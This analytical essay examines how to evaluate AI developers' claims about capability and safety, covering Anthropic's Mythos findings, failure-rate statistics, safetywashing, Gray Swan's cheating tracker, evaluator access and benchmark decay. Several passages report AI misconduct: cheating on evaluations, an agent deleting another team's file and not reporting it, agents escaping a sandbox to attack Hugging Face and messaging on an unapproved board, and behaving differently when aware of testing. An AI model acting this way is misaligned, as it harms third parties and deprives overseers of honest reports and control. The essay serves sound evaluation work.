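The clearest change since April is in who checks the reports. Carlini and colleagues had written that professionals would validate every report before it went to a maintainer, and that Anthropic would announce any change in advance. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, or 63%, had gone to maintainers without that independent check. Many maintainers had asked for this, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not review findings fast enough. But the change shifted much of the most tedious work to maintainers, whom Glasswing was supposed to help.

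### Which parts of the claim held up

Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview could find important flaws that experts had missed for years, and that it was far better than earlier models at exploiting them. Public records, Mozilla's fixes and AISI's simulations support this, and people who dismissed the announcement as pure marketing were wrong. As with next-generation antivirus, the advance was real but came with inflated figures.

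Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's claim that the model found flaws in every major operating system and browser. The ledger includes flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and a component of Firefox, but it covers only open-source software, so it leaves out anything the model found in Windows or macOS. Anthropic's statement that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May is also hard to check. A few partners, such as Cloudflare, gave numbers, but most companies have little reason to disclose how many flaws their products had.

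Anthropic overstated severity, most clearly for the worst flaws. In April it projected over a thousand critical flaws beyond those already reviewed. By November, outside firms had rated 1,868 findings in the ledger, 189 of them as critical and 1,222 as high. Thousands of findings still await review, so the projection could still prove correct. But Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so critical flaws are probably over-represented among those already in the ledger.

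The firms agreed with Claude's exact rating for 88% of these 1,868 findings, close to the 89% from April. This falls short of confirming the April figure, because the ledger used for the comparison excludes findings that reviewers rejected as false. Even within this favourable group, the firms gave a critical rating to only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical.

Whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model is the hardest part to judge. In June it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that, according to *Behold Mythos!*, restricts what users can do. In October Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members into a programme that gives approved security professionals different levels of access (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). If attacks had stayed rare in the two months before June, Anthropic could have credited its caution, and critics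 could have replied that the danger was never there. A rise in attacks would have been just as ambiguous, because attackers could have used other companies' models. Settling the question would require comparing the actual damage with the damage under an early public release, which never took place.

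## Safety claims by AI developers and the outsiders who check them

Anthropic could support its claims about Mythos by reporting software flaws that maintainers then fixed. A developer that says its model will not help a terrorist or deceive its users has no comparable evidence to offer. Developers make such safety claims in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models, and in safety frameworks, their policies on which dangers would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. They run most of the supporting tests themselves.

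### One success and any number of clean runs

One verified success is enough to establish a capability claim, even if the model fails elsewhere. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately added weaknesses. Both OpenAI models found a way in and completed the attack. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, though, so the test doesn't show whether a member of the public could get them to do the same.

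Passing a test is evidence of a skill only if the model didn't cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Cheating included looking up published solutions.

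A safety claim needs much more evidence, because a clean test record is what one would expect from a perfectly safe model and also from one that fails rarely. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance to 5%:

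(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Statisticians call the method behind this estimate the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
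|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But a developer would need about three million runs without a failure to claim a rate below one in a million uses, and even that rate may be too high for a catastrophic failure.

### Why real runs are not independent

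The rule of three is also too generous, because testers usually repeat a limited set of scenarios. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten repeats each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the repeats add nothing, and the limit is 10% instead of 1%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation is

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the failure rate could be as high as 5.5%.

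Repeating the tests can't correct a flaw that all the scenarios share. For example, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case all 300 clean runs would be misleading. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking benchmark escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Because the agents were in contact, evaluators could not treat their runs as 1,200 separate trials.

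A low failure rate is less reassuring when users are hostile, because they keep trying. The safety testing company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. In its November 2026 challenge, attackers succeeded against the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works.

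Ordinary use provides far more runs than any test, but those runs are useful evidence about safety only if someone notices and reports the failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that this happens. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and European rules do not require an independent investigation. An absence of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is safe, just as a year without reported incidents is weak evidence that a security operations center is keeping its network safe.

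### Three safety statements

Developers can still make testable safety claims by stating a measure, a threshold and a result that would refute the claim. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks. The policies METR first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help someone develop biological weapons, but such thresholds need not include a number.

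| Statement | Measure | Threshold | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Several tests, weighed by judgement | "Meaningful", with no number | None specified |
| Anthropic, August 2026: AI speeds up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Speed of progress, which has several possible indicators | 2 | An estimate clearly above 2 |
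| xAI, 2025: a model it deploys will be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test | Dishonesty rate on a public benchmark | 50% | A rate of 50% or more |

OpenAI's threshold, from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, is hard to apply to a borderline model. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but would treat it as "High" as a precaution. No test result could have shown whether that decision was right. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has separate sections for the tests of "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. A testable claim might be that novices with the model complete a harmless laboratory task at most five percentage points more often than novices without it, in a trial with several hundred people.

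METR was able to compare the number in Anthropic's statement, "less than two", with the company's private evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its August report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

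METR's criticism is fair, because the uncertainty is much larger than the distance from the threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so on a simple reading AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's statement may therefore well have been true, but it gave readers too little warning that it might be false.

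The statement from xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the easiest to refute because it sets a threshold on a specific benchmark, but the threshold is too loose to offer much protection. The benchmark, MASK, establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model lies when pressured to say something else. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model that lied in 49% of these tests would be acceptable.

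### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that a safety benchmark may also measure something other than safety. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and factual knowledge, into one capability score for each model. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

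Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. One such benchmark was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, so a model that simply knows more facts tends to do better. A developer could therefore train a more capable model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on honesty. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing, which means misrepresenting an improvement in capability as one in safety. It resembles category relabelling, in which a seller also puts a new name on something it already had.

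Scores on some benchmarks did not improve as models became more capable, including one that measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text-based games. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. Ren and colleagues advised researchers to focus on safety problems that general progress in capability does not solve, and to report how strongly a new benchmark correlates with capability.

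Suppose a new model scores 80 on a safety test and its predecessor scored 65. If other developers' models of the same general ability average 78, only 2 of the 15 points are evidence that the developer did anything special for safety. The developer can't cite the other 13 as evidence that its safety work succeeded, though they may still benefit users, because a model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for someone asking about medicine.

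Ren and several of the same colleagues introduced MASK in 2025, partly to address this problem. It compares a model's answers under pressure with the same model's stated beliefs, so knowing more facts doesn't automatically raise the score. Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but no more honest. That makes MASK a better measure of honesty than TruthfulQA, however lenient xAI's threshold was.

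### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result, but keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

The most widely reported benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to get credit for a task without doing it properly. Gray Swan placed 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

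| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Small gaps near the top mean much less, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is also an average over only 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Adding one scenario in which a particular model often cheats could raise its score several-fold.

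The rates do not apply directly to ordinary work, because Gray Swan looks for situations in which an agent might cheat, and most office tasks probably involve fewer such situations. But an agent that does thousands of tasks a day will encounter situations that nobody tested.

Ren and colleagues' question applies here too. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable. A capable agent may cheat less only because it can do more tasks honestly, and it may be just as willing to cheat when a task is too hard. Comparing cheating rates among models of similar ability would help show whether some are less willing to cheat. General ability can't explain all of the tracker's results, since the ranking changes with the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models, for example, weren't among the seven that cheated least, but they did well against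 indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it sells private evaluations to AI developers, much as NSS Labs sold tests to the security vendors it graded. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". It is also working with Nvidia, whose models it tests, on 12 more benchmarks.

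Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the OpenAI board committee that has the final say on releasing new models, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. An OpenAI model came first in the cheating test. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured it, and publishing poor results for Google and xAI risks annoying possible customers. But the tracker does not fully meet the definition of an independent test, because Gray Swan has financial and personal ties to some of the companies it grades.

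Outsiders can download the results for each model and environment and check the averages. They can't check the private tasks or judge whether a given action was cheating, and that judgement can change the result a great deal. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of records from one hacking benchmark, and that another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of passes. The three audits covered different models and counted different things, so they don't directly contradict one another. NIST also warned that its review tool could have missed cases. Gray Swan could address much of this concern by giving outside reviewers a sample of its records without telling them which model produced each one.

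### Reasons to call a model dangerous, and to call it safe

A security vendor nearly always benefits from saying that its product works. An AI developer can benefit from calling its model either safe or dangerous. A claim of safety reassures customers and regulators, and staying below a threshold in its own framework may spare the company expensive safeguards. Calling the model dangerous suggests that it is powerful, attracts attention and can justify limiting access to chosen partners. Schneier alleged this second kind of benefit when he complained that Project Glasswing was good publicity.

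In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration in research speed had not reached a factor of 2. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited AI's role in building the next generation of AI as the first reason for the industry to slow down. These positions don't contradict each other, and both could be sincere, but critics could accuse the company of playing down the danger in August and exaggerating it in September. If every statement can be put down to self-interest, a developer's motives don't help readers decide which statements are true, but they are a reason to look for evidence that the developer doesn't control.

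Employees often have better evidence than outsiders, but they depend on the company for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks*, 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". The dismissals don't show which side was right about the risks, but they may make other employees hesitate to speak publicly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent in September, proposed a better standard, urging people to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

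### What evaluators may see and publish

Developers hold most of the evidence, so outsiders can verify little without access to the company. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, but the arrangements that followed were quite different.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
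|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine human control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope | On site, limited to an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block a report but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Same as Apollo Research |

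Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some control because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators this material and let them publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

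For its assessment of research speed, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. METR published an estimate that was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own wording. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must largely trust METR's judgement.

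*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes that trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will. METR's willingness to criticise the August statement is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about access, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to choose its criticisms carefully.

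In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers told NPR the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

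Within three weeks, one of the assessors, Apollo Research, complained in public. It had announced that it would examine the models' training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect a model's intention to undermine control. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

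If Meinke's description is accurate, even a clean result would be almost no evidence of how OpenAI's models behave in internal use. OpenAI could still truthfully tell the public that outside experts had examined its model and found no problem. Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI had agreed. The right to explain those limits now looks as important as access, because readers can't interpret a clean report unless they know what the evaluators weren't allowed to examine.

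Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. An outsider with full access to a model's files could leak them, and evaluators may need months to learn a company's systems. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure and suited to their purpose. But a company that decides case by case what is appropriate can avoid awkward questions. Evaluators could agree on the scope with the company in writing and publish it before they start, so that readers would notice if it later shrank.

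Both companies have also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its programme fulfils its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

A company that pays its own auditor is commissioning a test. It could keep a pledge to be audited while showing the auditor very little, or drop the pledge later, as three large security vendors withdrew from MITRE's evaluations in 2025. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires listed companies to have an audit and sets rules for the auditors.

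## How much a claim should change your mind, and where the security comparison fails

Most readers will never see a developer's internal evidence, so they have to judge its claims from what is public. Bayes' theorem, which gives the share of a detector's alerts that are real, can help with this too. An announcement is weak evidence if the seller would probably have made it even if it were false, just as an alert is weak evidence if the product flags almost everything.

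### What an announcement is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. The seller would announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because announcing costs little and nobody can easily check. Starting from even odds, the theorem reduces to

belief after the announcement = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

Now suppose the reader learns that the product passed a test. Products that do what the seller says pass it 90% of the time, and products that don't pass it 10% of the time. Then

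belief after the test = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

The result depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 9 to 8 for the announcement and 9 to 1 for the test. It also depends on what the reader believed beforehand:

| Belief beforehand | After the announcement | After the passed test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 50% |
| 50% | 53% | 90% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

The reader would have learned more if the seller had said nothing. Silence is twice as likely when the claim is false (20%) as when it is true (10%), so it would lower the reader's belief in the claim from 50% to 33%. That is a reason to notice when a company stops publishing a result it used to advertise. Ten news articles repeating one announcement add no further evidence, because they all depend on the same statement.

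These percentages are invented, and a reader can only guess how often a given seller would make a false claim, but that guess can reasonably vary from case to case. For example, Microsoft had no commercial reason to invent the finding that its copilot slowed professionals down on one task, so that finding deserves more trust than the "astounding" gains in its flyer.

### One good result out of ten

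A passed test is much weaker evidence if the seller runs several tests and chooses which to publish. Suppose a useless product has a 10% chance of passing each test by luck. If the seller runs ten tests, the chance that the product fails them all is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the seller has a 65% chance of at least one pass to advertise. A good product that passes 90% of its tests will almost certainly have one too.

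If readers start from even odds and see only one win, their belief should depend on how many tests the seller ran:

| Tests the seller ran | Chance that a useless product wins at least one | Belief after seeing one win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |

If 20 tests were run, the published win is no stronger evidence than the announcement alone. But the full results of just ten tests would be close to conclusive, because a good product would usually win about nine of them and a useless one about one.

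A seller can report misleading results without meaning to deceive anyone. Its staff may try several versions, settings or ways of counting and report the one that worked best, as vendors did when they each picked a different percentage from the same MITRE evaluation. Sellers can prevent this by announcing the test and the measure in advance.

### Where AI claims are easier to check

Much of the trouble with security products arose because nobody could count the attacks. Many claims about AI are easier to check, because anyone can try a released model. A user can give it fifty questions with known answers and count the mistakes in an afternoon. A developer that expects such tests has more to lose from a false claim, so the 80% in the example is probably too high for released models. It may be about right for models that the developer keeps to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

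Some AI outputs can also be checked without trusting their source. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language with fixed rules, and a small program rejects it unless every step follows from earlier ones. A false theorem has almost no chance of passing, regardless of who wrote the proof or what they hoped to gain.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The collection included formal versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Retraction Watch (2026) counted 722 manuscripts, so OpenAI withdrew about 0.4% of them, and the quick correction is a good sign.

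People still need to check some things about a correct proof, such as whether the formal statement matches the problem it is supposed to solve. The proof also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that it solved or made progress on 372 (9%). That rate is extraordinary for open research problems, but a reader who saw only the successes might have guessed a much higher one.

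Public access is much less helpful for checking safety claims. By the rule of three, a user who sees no failures in fifty conversations can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 6%.

### Forecasters mostly expected too little

Security buyers learned to discount vendors' promises, but someone who applied the same discount to AI in 2025 would have made a series of bad predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

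| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
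| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both benchmarks, but had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

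Todd says he erred partly because he doubted that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often predicted a rate between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described an especially rapid rise of AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. They had worked on the scenario and filled it with specific predictions so that people could grade it.

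AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is weaker evidence against Todd than it first appears. Of its five predictions settled by September, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code by then. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, and those with the earliest deadlines settle first. These five fit Todd's finding that company leaders tend to be early, and they are too few to show much else.

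Todd also has a stake in his conclusion, since critics had accused him of believing company hype in his 2025 article on the subject. His evidence comes mostly from benchmarks and revenue, and he agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, as most forecasters expected. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. The gap between 32% and 94% shows that Todd's forecast of the score was wrong, but not how much more capable the models were than he expected.

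The forecasting record matters most for how likely a reader thinks a claim is before seeing test results. Someone who gives every bold capability claim a 10% chance will reach only 50% after a good test result, while someone who starts from even odds will reach 90% after the same result. Todd's review suggests that 10% was too low for many claims about what AI would soon be able to do. A deadline set by a company leader deserves more doubt than the capability itself. The forecasts concerned what AI could do, not what harm it would avoid, so their record doesn't make a safety claim more likely to be true.

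### Benchmarks that wear out

Cylance complained that standard antivirus tests reused files for which its rivals already had signatures. AI benchmarks become less reliable in a similar way when their answers appear in models' training data. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model receives the program's code and a description of the fault, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. AI developers routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models.

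OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious defects. In one case, the tests called a new function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. OpenAI also found that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could recite the original fix or details of the description for some problems, which meant the models had seen those problems in training.

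The two faults have opposite effects on scores, since defective problems lower them and remembered answers raise them. About 82 problems in the audit were defective, or 16% of the whole set. If a model could pass those only by remembering the answers, one that remembered none could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. A later model that scored 95% would probably have remembered more answers, whether or not it was a better programmer.

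OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and the best scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks could raise a score because their tests accepted incomplete fixes, while others could lower it by rejecting correct work.

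OpenAI published evidence against its own model and later retracted its own advice, and Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". These facts count against the suspicion that OpenAI gave up on the benchmark simply because progress on it had slowed. A worn-out benchmark also doesn't mean that models have stopped improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, concluded that capabilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

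### What a score of 97% leaves out

A sound benchmark can still mislead readers about how dependable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

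Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a question right four times out of four. If c of its six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with five correct answers out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but a consistency score of only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores of the four variants gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

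If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models. A company could therefore use a model quite safely for some work and keep it away from tasks that depend on counting things in pictures.

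People did less well on the benchmark than its title suggests. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did across the full set. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers, so there is no human score to compare with 85.8%. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. They work for Google, which makes some of the models tested, and a Google model graded the answers. However, they have released about a fifth of the questions so that outsiders can run them.

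### Seven questions to ask of a claim

Names can mislead as much as scores. In September 2026 an executive order told US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Researchers had generally used that term only for systems far more capable than people. An agency that announces a purchase of "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary AI product, such as a spam filter. As with category relabelling in security, a label this broad makes it hard to tell what the product does.

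A reader can guard against most of these problems with seven questions, the first of which covers the parts of a testable claim:

1. What do the main words mean, and what result would show that the claim is false?
2. How likely is it that the seller would have said this even if it were false?
3. Who chose the tasks, ran the test and graded the results?
4. How many results did the seller have, and which did it leave out?
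5. What would have happened without the product?
6. How often does the system fail when nobody helps it, and would anyone notice?
7. Have the tasks, the test or the system changed since the earlier figure?

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met this goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", and said that some of these tasks would take an experienced person "a few days".

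That definition is easy to meet. A system "can" carry out a task if it sometimes succeeds, and "human direction" might mean one instruction or constant correction. OpenAI gave no minimum success rate for meeting the goal. It had also publicly promised the result by a certain date, so it would have been under pressure to announce success in a doubtful case. Gear Live complained in *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself.

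Much of the September evidence was about how heavily researchers used agents. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. As Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, so it doesn't mean that each human researcher gained the equivalent of three more. An agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends the day making a discovery.

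OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The published success rates left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If the classifier found 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

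In November OpenAI published more useful numbers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a stricter measure than the definition requires, because an intern under human direction may ask for help. Even so, agents failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and both kinds of task are much shorter than "a few days". October's success rate falls by about a quarter when task length doubles. If it kept falling by a quarter with each further doubling, agents would finish about 20% of two-to-four-day tasks unaided. That is a guess from two data points. If it is right, agents can sometimes do days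 of work but usually need a supervisor.

The rise since March is also hard to interpret. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Better agents and better delegation could both have contributed.

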